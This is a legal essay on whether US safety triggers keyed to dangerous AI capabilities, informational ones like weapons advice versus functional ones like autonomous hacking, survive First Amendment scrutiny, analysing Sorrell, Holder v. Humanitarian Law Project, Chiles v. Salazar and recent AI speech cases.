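# Informational and Functional AI Capabilities as a Line for Safety Triggers under the First Amendment

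## The distinction and the law it has to satisfy

Some AI rules, and many more proposals, impose duties on a developer once its model can do something dangerous. In the United States, drafters of such rules have to consider the First Amendment, which bars the government from abridging the freedom of speech, because much of a language model's output is text. How serious the problem is may depend on which dangerous capability triggers the duties.

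Suppose a user asks a model how an intruder would get into a hospital's computer network, and the model writes out a method. The user then gives the same model a command line and an internet connection and asks it to break in, and it does. The written method harms nobody until a person reads it, trusts it and acts on it, whereas the break-in does not depend on anyone reading the model's output.

The first request draws on an informational capability, whose danger comes from what the model tells a person, who must then decide to act. The second draws on a functional capability, whose danger comes from what the model does itself, through tools, code it runs or machines it controls. A model that uses tools to pursue a task over many steps is an agent. Only the first case involves human intercession, meaning that a person's own judgment stands between an output and its effect. The same underlying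 skill may serve both requests, so the distinction can classify dangers but not models.

People can still be legally responsible for what an AI does with its functional capabilities. In August 2026, Techdirt reported a ruling by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, that a person, not the AI agent, does the "accessing" under the federal hacking law. It can be hard to tell which person. The ruling concerns blame and does not change the factual difference between informational and functional capabilities, since the harm still came about without anyone reading an explanation and deciding to use it.

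### Capability triggers

A capability trigger is a legal rule that imposes duties on a developer once a model can do, or testers find it able to do, a specified thing. The capability might be giving a novice real help in making a nerve agent, or breaking into defended networks without human help. For the nerve agent, testers would want to measure uplift, which is how much better people perform a task with the model's help than without it. For the networks, they can watch whether the model gets in. The rule may then require only further testing or a report to a regulator, or it may bar release.

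*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes an option at the strict end of the range, called approval regulation. A developer would need a government license at up to three points: before training a model, before publishing its weights (the numbers that let anyone run a copy), and before opening an API (the connection through which customers' software uses a model on the developer's own machines). The paper bases this approach on aircraft certification, the staged review of new drugs, and the separate permits a nuclear plant needs for construction and operation. It leaves future policymakers to decide exactly what would trigger the license requirement. A finding that a model has a given capability is an obvious candidate.

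The choice of consequence matters because American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, rules that stop speech before it happens. Mark and Scher expect that classifying AI research as secret would count as a classic prior restraint. Such a restraint is presumptively unconstitutional, and the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. Mark and Scher, who favor restricting dangerous models, are more hopeful about model licensing. They predict that even if the First Amendment applies, courts would treat a license as an administrative restraint and allow it, because the procedure gives an aggrieved developer enough safeguards.

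### The order in which a court reasons

A judge hearing a free speech challenge first asks whether the First Amendment covers the activity at all. It does not cover most of what law regulates. Laws outside its coverage, such as speed limits and building codes, need little more than a rational reason, so a challenger who cannot show coverage has little chance of winning.

If the First Amendment covers the activity, the judge looks at how the law determines what it applies to. A content-based law applies to speech because of its subject or message. A ban on loudspeakers after ten at night is content-neutral, while a ban on using loudspeakers to criticize the mayor is content-based. Some laws apply to speech only because it is tied to unlawful conduct, or only for reasons unrelated to its content, and lawyers call this speech incident to conduct. For example, antitrust law applies to two firms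 that fix prices even though they do it in words.

The answer determines the level of scrutiny. Most content-based laws face strict scrutiny, which few survive because the government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Laws that burden speech for reasons unrelated to its content face intermediate scrutiny, a milder test under which the interest must be important and the law must not burden substantially more speech than that interest requires. After choosing the test, the judge weighs the government's evidence and decides whether the law survives.

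A covered activity is protected if, at that last step, the court weighs the government's reasons and finds that the Amendment shields the activity from the particular law. People often confuse coverage with protection, which makes the stakes of the AI question look larger than they are. A ruling that chatbot output is speech would require the government to defend a safety law under one of the two tests, but would not by itself strike the law down.

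The two triggers fare differently under this sequence. The nerve agent rule identifies the dangerous model by the subject of the information it can give, so a developer will argue that it regulates content. The government can answer that the rule applies to an ability, before the model has told anyone anything, but this answer is not strong, because the ability is only the prospect of speech on that subject. For the network rule, the government has two defenses that come earlier in the sequence. It can argue that the First Amendment does not apply, because breaking into a computer is not speech. If that fails, it can argue that the rule applies regardless of any message, and ask for the milder test.

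### Whose speech is at stake

The First Amendment rights at issue belong to the people and companies around a model, so none of this depends on the model itself having rights. At a September 2026 panel in a House office building, organized by NetCaucus (2026), Corbin Barthold of the industry group NetChoice compared a language model to a video camera, saying that both are tools of speech and neither is a person. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology agreed that robots have no First Amendment rights.

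The strongest claim is probably the listener's. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required Americans to request foreign communist propaganda before the post office would deliver it. The foreign governments that sent it had doubtful rights of their own, but the addressees' rights were enough. In the *Virginia Pharmacy* case (1976), the Court struck down a ban on advertising drug prices, largely because customers had a keen interest in knowing them. Dobson Santiago (2026), in *The Listener's First Amendment*, builds on both cases to argue that if a listener's claim can survive when the speaker has none, so can a user's claim to read a chatbot's answer. On the panel, Barthold gave the example of Aristotle, whom Americans have a right to read even though he is dead and was never American.

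Users also have an interest in the tools they use to speak. A tax on a newspaper's ink and paper is a First Amendment problem even though neither is itself speech, and someone who drafts a speech with a chatbot can make a similar complaint about a law that takes the chatbot away.

Developers may also have a speech claim of their own. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a social media platform's selection and arrangement of other people's posts as expressive. Developers also choose what data to train on, whether the model jokes, and how hard it pushes back when a user is wrong. Barthold counts these choices as protected editorial decisions. Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, on the same panel, was more cautious. She said that some of what developers do in building a chatbot is expressive and a lot of it is not, and that it is difficult to tell which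 is which. Her view seems safer to plan around, because it is hard to see what idea a company expresses by leaving a model able to break a digital lock.

### What courts have decided about AI output

Courts have not settled whether AI output is speech. The fullest discussion is in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Character Technologies runs an app where users talk with chatbots that play characters. Megan Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself following months of intimate exchanges with chatbots, mostly ones playing characters from *Game of Thrones*. The defendants asked the court to dismiss every claim, arguing that the output was speech and that the app's users had a right to receive it.

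Judge Anne Conway ruled on May 21, 2025, that the company could assert its users' rights, much as the Supreme Court once let a beer seller challenge a law on behalf of the young men it could not serve. In a footnote, she cited an appeals court decision about a talking cat and added that the chatbot is not a person and has no rights under the Bill of Rights.

She then turned to whether there was any speech for those users to receive. The defendants had argued by analogy that chatbots resemble the computer-run characters in video games, or people posting on social media, both of which courts have protected. Conway replied that a party must show how a new medium is similar to a protected one, not just that it is, and in particular that it expresses something. The defendants had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech". Conway drew on Justice Amy Coney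 Barrett's concurring opinion in *Moody*. Barrett had wondered whether any human being makes an expressive choice when a platform uses an AI tool to remove hateful posts and the model decides what is hateful. Conway thought the app's output looked closer to that case "at this stage", so she was not prepared to hold that it was speech.

The ruling is narrower than its reputation suggests. Conway was deciding a motion to dismiss, where a judge takes the plaintiff's allegations as true, and she faulted the defendants as much for arguing their position thinly as for the position itself. Barrett's passage consists of questions about content moderation in a nonbinding opinion. Dobson Santiago also stresses a gap in Conway's reasoning: she let the company assert its listeners' rights but then looked for a human speaker's choice, although the speaker's rights did not matter in the listener cases.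 No appellate court will review the ruling, because the parties settled in January 2026.

In *Garcia*, Conway also let the product liability claims go forward so far as they arose from defects in the app, such as the lack of age checks, and not from ideas or expressions within it. A federal judge thus found it workable, at least at the start of a case, to separate what a system expresses from how it works, though she was sorting parts of a lawsuit rather than kinds of capability.

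Two days before Conway's order, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation suit by a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely accused of embezzlement. The court applied ordinary defamation rules, including those the First Amendment imposes, but did not decide whether the Amendment covers a chatbot's output.

The most direct test now under way is in Minnesota, which forbids developers and website operators to let users create realistic images that add an intimate body part missing from the original photograph of an identifiable person. This is close to a trigger on output, since the developer's duty depends on what its tool can make. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued in July 2026, calling the law a content-based restriction on speech. According to the case tracker AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the penalty is $500,000 per violation, and on September 4 the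 trial judge refused to block the law because xAI had waited too long and had shown no irreparable harm. He did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win on free speech. MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reported that the Eighth Circuit put the law on hold on October 2 while the suit proceeds. This helps xAI, but the order is provisional and does not settle the constitutional question.

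*Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the opposite outcome in a related case, where a judge ruled that personalized social media feeds for minors mirror the users' own interests and are not free speech under the First Amendment. The case did not involve a chatbot, but a feed that automatically shows each user whatever the software predicts the user will like is another of the examples Barrett raised in *Moody*.

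More decisions are coming. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* covers a federal case over a mass shooting at Florida State University, in which the plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan. That claim is almost entirely about informational capability. *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* (Barthold, 2026) and *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* (Lyons, 2026) already argue for coverage, while Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* sets out the contrary view that text without communicative intent is not speech.

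### The hypothesis

If courts hold that AI output is not speech, the line between telling and doing loses most of its constitutional value. A legislature could then write either kind of trigger without defending it as a speech regulation, at least for output. The line matters if the First Amendment covers informational output, and a drafter should assume that it will. *Garcia* shows only one trial judge's reluctance, on a thin record, to treat AI output as speech. The listener cases support coverage, as does the Supreme Court's statement in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) that creating and disseminating information is speech.

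On that assumption, the hypothesis to test is that a trigger based on action avoids the argument that it regulates information. This is an inference from the case law, and no court has announced it as a rule. The main support for it is that the usual claimants have weaker First Amendment claims once a model acts. When an agent breaks into a hospital network, the listener receives nothing except perhaps a note that the job is done. Even Barthold, who finds the chatbot case fairly straightforward, told the NetCaucus audience that agents complicate it, and Ruane listed as an open question how the First Amendment applies, if at all, when an agent buys the wrong airline ticket.

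Dobson Santiago draws a similar line between expression that communicates ideas to a human audience, which the First Amendment covers, and a system's functional design, which it does not. He explains that this line is fragile because a design defect can consist of what a system says, as with a chatbot built to hold a lonely teenager with manipulative talk. A lawnmower without a blade guard, by contrast, is defective whatever it communicates. Functional capabilities should avoid this problem more often, because the harm from an intrusion does not depend on anyone reading the text. They may not avoid it entirely, since an agent works by writing commands and code, which people can read.

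A law that bans the release of a model because it can hack still restricts information, even though its trigger is functional. A general-purpose model that can break into networks can also explain tax law and draft campaign speeches, and an order that keeps it off the market withholds all of that from listeners.

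## Pharmacy records: Sorrell v. IMS Health

A developer challenging an informational trigger would probably begin with the statement in *Sorrell v. IMS Health Inc.* (2011) that creating and disseminating information is speech. In that case, six justices of the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that kept drug companies from using pharmacy records to market drugs to doctors. The justices did not need the statement to reach that result, so the case helps a developer in a somewhat different way than the statement suggests.

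### The data trade and Vermont's law

Drug companies promote their products to doctors through detailing. A salesperson, or detailer, visits a doctor's office with samples and medical studies to persuade the doctor to prescribe a drug. Visits are expensive, so companies mostly use them for high-profit brand-name drugs still under patent. A detailer who knows what the doctor already prescribes can make a better pitch. Pharmacies receive the prescriber's name with each prescription, and many sold this information to data miners such as IMS Health, which produced reports on doctors' prescribing habits and leased the reports to manufacturers.

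Vermont's Prescription Confidentiality Law of 2007 broke this chain in three places, unless the doctor consented:

- Pharmacies, health insurers and similar businesses could not sell records that identified the prescriber.
- They could not let anyone use the records to market a prescription drug, which in effect stopped them from disclosing the records for marketing.
- Manufacturers and their detailers could not use the information for marketing.

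The statute defined marketing to include any activity that influences a drug's sales or market share. Its exceptions let the records go to researchers, the police, insurers checking compliance with their lists of preferred drugs, and people sending patients educational material about treatment. The same act funded a program to teach doctors about cost-effective prescribing, including brand-name drugs whose patents had expired or soon would. Some other states ran similar programs and used prescriber data to choose which doctors to visit.

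In findings attached to the law, the legislature said that the goals of drug marketing often conflict with the state's goals, and that the "marketplace for ideas" about medicines is frequently one-sided because brand-name companies spend so much on marketing. It found that doctors had no time to follow the research and relied on detailers, so they made decisions using incomplete and biased information. It also found that costs rose and that doctors adopted new drugs before anyone knew how they compared with older ones. The legislature believed prescriber data made these problems worse by letting detailers choose which doctors to target and tailor what they told them.

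Three data miners and an association of brand-name drug manufacturers sued. The trial judge upheld the law, but the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Vermont, reversed. The First Circuit had already upheld similar laws in New Hampshire and Maine. The Congressional Research Service's *Sorrell v. IMS Health, Inc.* (2011) explains that the First Circuit saw the New Hampshire law as a regulation of conduct, like antitrust law's ban on agreements in restraint of trade, and thought the data had become a commodity like beef jerky. The Second Circuit replied that the First Amendment protects even dry information with no political or artistic value. The Supreme Court took the case to settle the conflict and sided with the Second Circuit on June 23, 2011.

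### What carried the judgment

Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for the majority, noted that academic researchers could buy the records, and that Vermont could apparently supply them to organizations that wanted to counter the brand-name companies' message. Detailers could neither obtain nor use them. The law therefore disfavored speech based on its content (marketing) and the speaker (manufacturers). In its findings, the legislature had complained of messages that conflicted with its own goals, and Kennedy thought this showed that it was aiming at a viewpoint. He concluded that the law called for "heightened" scrutiny.

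Kennedy then took up Vermont's defenses, one of which was that selling, transferring and using data is conduct, not speech. He replied that the Court had already held that "the creation and dissemination of information are speech", citing cases on beer labels and a credit report, among others. He said only that there was "a strong argument" for calling the prescriber data itself speech. Vermont had asked for an exception to the rule that information is speech, but Kennedy saw no need to consider one because the law would fail even if the data were a mere commodity. He compared Vermont's law to one that forbids trade magazines to buy ink, which would burden what they print.

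The judgment rested on the fact that the law singled out certain content and speakers. Kennedy had settled on heightened scrutiny five pages before he wrote that information is speech, and he then explained how to reach the same result without that proposition. The sentence, which AI developers like to quote, is therefore closer to dictum, a remark on which the decision did not depend. It still carries weight because it reports what earlier cases had held, and judges still have to work out its reach, as in the Third Circuit's *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), which concerns computer code for printing guns.

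The ink comparison limits what a government would gain from a ruling that AI output is not speech. Even if courts held that a chatbot's answers are a mere product, a law that denied chatbots only to political consultants would still face a serious First Amendment problem, because it would burden what the consultants want to say. The comparison is much less useful to a developer whose model can explain how to make a nerve agent. A safety trigger based on that capability is aimed at users who want to make a weapon, and making a weapon is not speech. Some users would want the same information to write about it, but the law would not single them out for what they planned to write.

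Kennedy applied heightened scrutiny but did not say exactly how strict it had to be. He wrote that Vermont lost even under the milder test for commercial speech, which requires a law to directly advance a substantial interest and to fit that interest. The state's claim to be protecting doctors' privacy failed because pharmacies could share the records with anyone for any reason except marketing. Its claim to be protecting doctors from harassment failed because they could refuse to see detailers. Making health care cheaper was a proper aim, but Vermont pursued it by making one side's speech less effective.

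Kennedy added that a law allowing disclosure only in a few narrow, well-justified circumstances would have presented a very different case. This seems to be the opinion's most practical advice for drafting an AI law. If a weapons trigger applied to commercial chatbots but exempted equally capable models from favored developers, a court could doubt that the legislature was worried about weapons.

### Breyer's dissent

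Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Justices Ruth Bader Ginsburg and Elena Kagan, saw Vermont's law as an ordinary regulation of business. In his view, the state had withheld some data that would have helped companies write better sales pitches, but had not forbidden anyone to say anything. Breyer would have asked only whether the law's harm to speech was out of proportion to the state's regulatory aims, and given those aims considerable weight.

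Breyer objected most to applying heightened scrutiny whenever a rule is "content-based" or "speaker-based," because business regulation often draws both kinds of distinction. Electricity regulators oversee what companies say about electricity but not about other subjects. The Food and Drug Administration can stop a manufacturer from suggesting an unapproved use of a drug to a doctor, while an independent researcher remains free to advise the doctor against that use. Breyer warned that if such distinctions bring heightened scrutiny, judges will again strike down economic policies they dislike, as they did in the era of *Lochner v. New York* (1905). Kennedy answered that the Constitution does not enact a theory of free markets but does enact the First Amendment.

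Breyer also disputed the facts. He found no evidence that Vermont had ever used prescriber data to promote generic drugs, or that the data circulated widely, since the state's pharmacy rules already forbade giving it to unauthorized people. He would have upheld the law even under the intermediate test for commercial speech.

A state could cite Breyer's reasoning to defend an AI licensing law, since licensing a dangerous model looks much like licensing a drug, but Breyer relied on two facts that have no counterpart in AI. The drug industry had been under heavy federal regulation since 1906, and the prescriber records existed only because regulation made pharmacies keep them, whereas no regulator requires a developer to train its model on chemistry. A majority of the Court could therefore adopt Breyer's view of Vermont's law and still reject a weapons trigger.

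### The argument against a weapons trigger

If the nerve agent trigger required a license before release, a developer could use *Sorrell* to challenge it. The developer would argue that the model's output is information, that the law singles out that information by its subject, and that the harm the state fears occurs only when listeners act on what they have learned. Kennedy said that this kind of harm could not justify Vermont's law.

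#### Is the output information?

Instructions for making a chemical are plainly information in the ordinary sense. The lower courts in the Vermont case compared a ban on selling prescriber data to a ban on selling cookbooks, laboratory results or train schedules, and such instructions are close to a cookbook. The Free Speech Center's *How Does the First Amendment Govern Liability for AI* says that information of general utility belongs to the First Amendment tradition as surely as political debate does.

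The best reply is that speech needs a speaker with rights, and Salib (2024) argues in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* that a model's answers have no such speaker. The Supreme Court protected video games because they convey their makers' ideas to players, but in his view no developer or user conveys their own thoughts through a chatbot's answer. Salib accepts, however, that listeners have their own constitutional interest, so his reply weakens this step but does not remove it.

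*Sorrell* also weakens the government's other reply, that its trigger applies to an ability and not to speech. Kennedy wrote that the difference between burdening speech and banning it is a matter of degree, and that content-based burdens must pass the same test as content-based bans. If a developer needs a license because of the information its model would give people, the license requirement is a burden on communicating that information.

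#### Does the law choose by subject?

Salib points out that the only way to separate forbidden instructions for a toxin from permitted instructions for bubble bath is to look at the content. He also thinks an effective law would have to cover more than the worst cases, because users regularly find prompts that get around a model's safety training (jailbreaking). Regulators would therefore want a buffer zone, in which they would treat a model that explains tear gas or rat poison as one that might also be prompted to give the recipe for the nerve agent VX. A wider zone would cover more lawful information and make it harder to show that the law is narrowly tailored.

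Still, the weapons trigger does not discriminate by viewpoint, which was the most damaging flaw in Vermont's law. A model that explains nerve agents would need the license whether its output condemned chemical warfare or praised it. Kennedy wrote that finding a law content-based and, in practice, viewpoint-discriminatory ordinarily all but decides the case against it. A law based only on subject matter still faces strict scrutiny if the output is protected speech, but it has a better chance of surviving. Salib thinks a law confined to the most dangerous outputs, such as instructions for VX, might survive.

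The legislature could lose this advantage through careless drafting. In *Sorrell*, Vermont's own legislative findings supplied much of the evidence against the state. An AI law would have the same problem if its preamble objected to chatbots spreading ideas at odds with the state's values, but not if its findings covered likely casualties and measured uplift.

Courts consider who made a statement about a law's purpose. xAI challenged A.B. 2013, a California law that makes developers disclose their training data, and alleged that the state wanted to influence the views its models express. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, quotes the response that the language xAI relied on, about data "riddled" with biases, came from a labor federation that supported the bill, not from a legislator or the statute. An outsider's argument for a bill therefore counts for much less than formal findings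 like Vermont's.

#### Is fear of instruction the same as fear of persuasion?

Vermont worried that polished sales pitches would persuade doctors to prescribe expensive drugs. Justice Kennedy answered that "the fear that speech might persuade provides no lawful basis for quieting it." A developer will argue that the nerve agent rule rests on the same fear.

The two fears seem to me[...]

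## Expert advice: Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project and Chiles v. Salazar

Vermont argued in *Sorrell* that trading pharmacy data is conduct, and it lost. Other governments have had a stronger basis for the same argument because their laws also covered acts other than speech. A ban on supporting terrorists mostly applies to people who send money or guns, and a ban on a harmful medical treatment can cover electric shocks. The Supreme Court has decided two cases in which a law like that covered someone who only talks, one about terrorism and one about therapy, and in both it held that the government was regulating speech. The government still won the terrorism case, which makes it the most useful precedent for anyone defending a trigger on weapons advice.

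### Law lessons for the PKK

Federal law makes it a crime to knowingly give "material support or resources" to a group the Secretary of State has designated a foreign terrorist organization. Material support includes money, weapons and safehouses. It also includes "training", which means teaching a specific skill rather than general knowledge, and "expert advice or assistance", which means advice drawn from specialized knowledge.

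The plaintiffs in the Supreme Court case *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) wanted to offer only speech, and none of them had been prosecuted when they sued. Ralph Fertig, a retired administrative law judge and president of a human rights organization, was one of several who wanted to teach members of the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK) to settle disputes peacefully through international law and to petition the United Nations. The PKK sought a Kurdish state in southeastern Turkey and was on the government's list of foreign terrorist organizations. A State Department official put the deaths from its insurgency at more than 22,000.

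The government asked for intermediate scrutiny, arguing that the statute generally regulates conduct. It relied on *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), in which the Court upheld the conviction of a man who burned his draft card in protest. The law he broke banned destroying draft cards for any reason. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for six justices, rejected the comparison because whether Fertig could lawfully speak to the PKK depended on what he said. He could talk to the group about general matters, but teaching it a specific skill was a crime.

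Roberts thought the case was closer to *Cohen v. California* (1971). Paul Cohen had worn a jacket with a vulgar anti-draft slogan in a courthouse corridor, and California convicted him of disturbing the peace. People usually disturb the peace through conduct such as brawling, but Cohen had only displayed words, so the Court treated his conviction as a punishment for speech.

Roberts said that this called for a "more demanding" test than the one in *O'Brien*, but he did not name the test. Margulies (2011), in *Advising Terrorism*, read the decision as a departure from the strict scrutiny that content-based rules had received since the late 1960s. In 2026, however, the Court said its ruling had demanded strict scrutiny. Under that description, a government can no longer argue that weapons advice deserves a more lenient test, but *Humanitarian Law Project* also becomes one of the few cases in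 which a content-based law has survived strict scrutiny.

### Why the ban survived

Everyone agreed that fighting terrorism is a compelling aim, but they disputed whether teaching terrorist groups peaceful skills helps terrorists. Congress had found that these groups are "so tainted by their criminal conduct" that any contribution assists that conduct, and Roberts accepted several ways this could be true. Support frees up resources a group can spend on violence. It also lends the group legitimacy, which helps with recruiting and fundraising, and angers allies such as Turkey. The PKK might also use negotiating skills to buy time and rearm.

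The evidence for all this was thin, and much of it came from one official's affidavit, but Roberts thought it was enough. He wrote that courts are poorly placed to gather facts about national security, that the statute was preventive, and that the government did not have to "conclusively link all the pieces in the puzzle". He deferred to the political branches only on facts, and said the Court would still decide what the First Amendment means.

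He also stressed that the statute covered only speech addressed to a designated group, or made under its direction or in coordination with it, by someone who knew what the group was. Fertig remained free to write about the PKK, to advocate before the United Nations and even to join the PKK. Roberts called the exemption for independent advocacy the most important sign that Congress had been careful. He added that the Court was not suggesting that a ban on independent speech would survive, even if the government showed that such speech benefits terrorists, or that Congress could extend the statute's ban to domestic organizations. Justia's *Material Support of Terrorist Organizations* likewise attributes the outcome to the statute's narrowness and to deference, and observes that the Court said little about the plaintiffs' interest in speaking.

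Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting with Justices Ruth Bader Ginsburg and Sonia Sotomayor, could not see how a lesson in petitioning the United Nations could be turned into violence as money can. He wrote that the risk of someone putting innocent knowledge to bad use is "omnipresent", so a court that accepts speculation about it could allow a ban on teaching any subject once national security is at stake. Cole (2013), who had argued the plaintiffs' case, similarly wrote that public debate needs firm limits on the government's power to punish speech for harm it might lead to. Breyer has the stronger argument on the evidence. He pointed out that Roberts's only support for the theory about buying time was a single reference to a book that the government had not mentioned.

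### What this implies for weapons advice

*Humanitarian Law Project* helps a government defending the nerve agent trigger. The Court accepted that lessons in international law might further terrorism, so it should have less trouble accepting that instructions for making a nerve agent might, since they are more directly connected to the harm. The trigger is also preventive, like the terrorism statute, and a government cannot wait for an attack to prove its point. Measurements of uplift, including the evidence on biological advice, could give the government a firmer record than the affidavit did in that case.

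The terrorism statute is hard to compare to a weapons trigger because it depended on who the listener was. Fertig could have published his lessons in a book for anyone to buy, as long as he acted independently of the PKK, but he could not teach a group he knew was on the terrorism list. A weapons trigger applies because of what the model can tell anyone, including chemists, novelists and the curious, and the developer usually doesn't know who is asking. The trigger therefore comes close to regulating independent speech, which Roberts excluded from the holding.

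A government could answer that a chatbot is more like a private tutor than a book, because it tailors its reply to one person and corrects their mistakes. That comparison fairly describes how the help works, but it does not show that the developer has the knowledge the terrorism statute required. A rule that forbade developers to knowingly give weapons training to designated groups would fit the precedent well, but it would do little about a person acting alone whom the developer does not know.

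The deference in Holder may not fully apply either. Chief Justice Roberts deferred to Congress and the executive branch on foreign affairs, where both have experience and secret information. A state legislature regulating chatbots has a weaker claim to deference.

Drafters might still borrow the statute's distinction between a specific skill and general knowledge. A trigger that covered working instructions for a listed agent, but not textbook chemistry, would burden much less speech. But the same distinction led Roberts to call the terrorism statute content-based, because applying it required officials to examine what a speaker said. Narrowing a weapons trigger this way would therefore improve its chances under strict scrutiny but leave no realistic chance of avoiding that test.

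### When a state calls talk a treatment

Colorado made the conduct argument again before the Supreme Court in *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026). A 2019 state law bars licensed counselors from practicing "conversion therapy" on minors, meaning any practice or treatment that attempts to change a client's sexual orientation or gender identity. The law allows counselors to offer acceptance and support, and to assist a client undergoing gender transition. A counselor who breaks the law risks a fine, probation or the loss of her license.

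Kaley Chiles, a licensed counselor, uses no drugs, devices or physical techniques. Some of her young clients want help reducing unwanted attractions or feeling at ease with their bodies, and she wanted to talk with them about those goals. She challenged the law only as it applied to her conversations and did not contest its ban on physical methods.

The trial court and the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Colorado, ruled against her, reasoning that the law regulates professional conduct and affects speech only incidentally, so the state needed only a rational reason for it. On March 31, 2026, the Supreme Court reversed, 8–1. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that Chiles's speech "does not become conduct just because the State may call it that", and that words like "treatment" and "therapeutic modality" made no difference. A court must ask whether the law regulates speech in the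 case at hand, regardless of what it regulates in other cases. Gorsuch cited *Cohen* and *Humanitarian Law Project* for this because in both the government had relied on a law that mostly regulated conduct.

He then found that Colorado's law discriminated by viewpoint, not just by subject. It let Chiles tell a gay teenager that she would help him accept himself, but not that she would help him change. Viewpoint discrimination was also the flaw that had counted most against Vermont. The justices sent the case back rather than strike the law down themselves, because the lower courts had applied too weak a test.

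NetChoice's *SCOTUS to Colorado* argues that the ruling clarified existing doctrine without changing it, and that it matters well beyond counseling because governments can no longer relabel speech as conduct. NetChoice is an industry group with a stake in the issue, but its reading seems right, given how heavily Gorsuch relied on the older cases.

### The two questions

Colorado also argued that even if Chiles was speaking, her speech was incident to conduct, because the law as a whole mainly concerned medical treatment. Gorsuch replied that a state could say the same of "teaching or protesting", which are also activities. Instead of measuring how much conduct a law covers, he wrote, a court should ask two other questions.

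One question is whether the law restricts the speech only because it is integrally related to unlawful conduct. Gorsuch's example was speech that promotes the sale of contraband, which is often part of the crime. Colorado failed on this point because there was no separate crime. Chiles's clients could lawfully try to change their behavior or feelings, and the state conceded that an unlicensed life coach could lawfully give the same advice.

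The other question is whether the law restricts expressive conduct only for reasons unrelated to its content, as when a ban on outdoor fires happens to stop someone from burning a flag. Colorado's law failed this test too, because it depended on which way the counselor was trying to lead the client.

Colorado also appealed to tradition, and Gorsuch's answers bear on any plan to license AI models. The state compared its ban to medical licensing, but he noted that the first state bill to license counselors apparently passed only in 1976, and that licensing laws have usually set qualifications rather than dictated opinions. Chatbot licensing would have even less history to support it. Malpractice suits, he wrote, leave more room for speech because the patient must prove an injury and that the professional's breach of duty caused it. On that reasoning, a law that made developers pay for harm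 their models had demonstrably caused would be easier to defend under the First Amendment than one that made them get permission before their models could answer.

### Kagan, Jackson and a law that takes no side

Justice Elena Kagan, who had argued *Humanitarian Law Project* for the government as Solicitor General, joined Gorsuch's opinion and wrote separately, with Sotomayor. She agreed that Colorado had discriminated by viewpoint, and said that a law banning therapy that affirms a gay or transgender identity would fail for the same reason. But a law that was content-based and viewpoint-neutral would raise "a different and more difficult question". Kagan wrote that the Court applies strict scrutiny, its strictest test, when there is a realistic possibility that officials are suppressing ideas, and has often relaxed it when there is none. The Court had declined to apply strict scrutiny to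 a trademark restriction two years earlier for that reason. She thought that viewpoint-neutral rules about what doctors and counselors say to patients might deserve the same treatment, but did not decide the question.

Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, the lone dissenter, would have looked at the state's objective. She argued that if a state restricts a professional's words only as part of regulating medical care, the restriction is incidental even when it depends on content. She drew this argument from *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), in which the Court contrasted a notice that California made pregnancy clinics post for everyone with an older Pennsylvania rule about what doctors must tell a patient before an abortion, because only the Pennsylvania rule was tied to a medical procedure. Jackson considered talk therapy a medical procedure too, and argued that providing harmful care "via speech instead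 of scalpel" does not make it less harmful. She warned that states might lose the power to discipline therapists whose words are cruel or incompetent.

The nerve agent trigger most resembles the law Kagan described because it is viewpoint-neutral. It is hard to name an idea that disappears from public discussion when a model withholds the steps for making a nerve agent. The resemblance weakens as the trigger covers more subjects. Officials have opinions on pesticide safety and the origins of a pandemic, so a court might suspect that rules about models discussing those subjects were meant to protect the officials' own views.

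Jackson doubted that such neutrality is possible. In a footnote she called Kagan's offer a mirage, because every standard of care reflects the state's view of what is safe, and a therapist disciplined for neglecting a client's "best interests" has in effect said something the state disapproves of. Kagan replied that this collapses a well-settled distinction. The exchange gives drafters a reason to avoid triggers based on "harmful" or "irresponsible" advice, which invite officials to judge opinions in a way that a trigger based on a working synthesis route for a listed agent does not.

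Justice Jackson's dissent in Chiles gives AI regulation less support than it appears to. Her approach would favor the government if it extended to AI, because a safety law aims to prevent casualties, not to silence anyone. But she limited her argument to licensed professionals treating patients under a recognized standard of care, and she supported it with a history of medical licensing that she traced to 1639. A chatbot is not a licensed professional with patients, and chatbots have no comparable history of licensing.

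Kagan's view had two votes, and she put it tentatively. Gorsuch's opinion, which she joined, keeps strict scrutiny as the general rule. A drafter should therefore write a weapons trigger to meet strict scrutiny and not rely on a court applying a more lenient test.

### A trigger on "weapons planning"

A legislature might try to avoid strict scrutiny by writing a law that never mentions information or advice. The law could require a license for any model that can "perform weapons planning" and define planning to include producing a synthesis route, a shopping list or a production schedule at a user's request.

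This is Colorado's argument with "performance" in place of "treatment." Here, a person types a question and the model writes an answer. If that answer is speech, calling it a performance doesn't change that.

The law does better than Colorado's on the question of unlawful conduct, because making a nerve agent is a crime. But the speech must be integrally related to that crime. When a dealer offers contraband for sale, the offer is a step in a particular illegal transaction. A capability trigger applies before release, when no user has asked anything and nobody has begun a crime. After release, the same answer might go to a poisoner, a student or an arms inspector, so the law cannot be restricting it *only* because of its tie to a crime. A narrower rule could pass, such as one that punished a developer for knowingly helping a user who had announced a plan to kill people, but that would be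 a law about aiding crimes rather than a capability trigger.

The law plainly fails on the question about content because, as Salib argued about toxins and bubble bath, a regulator has to read a plan to know whether it counts.

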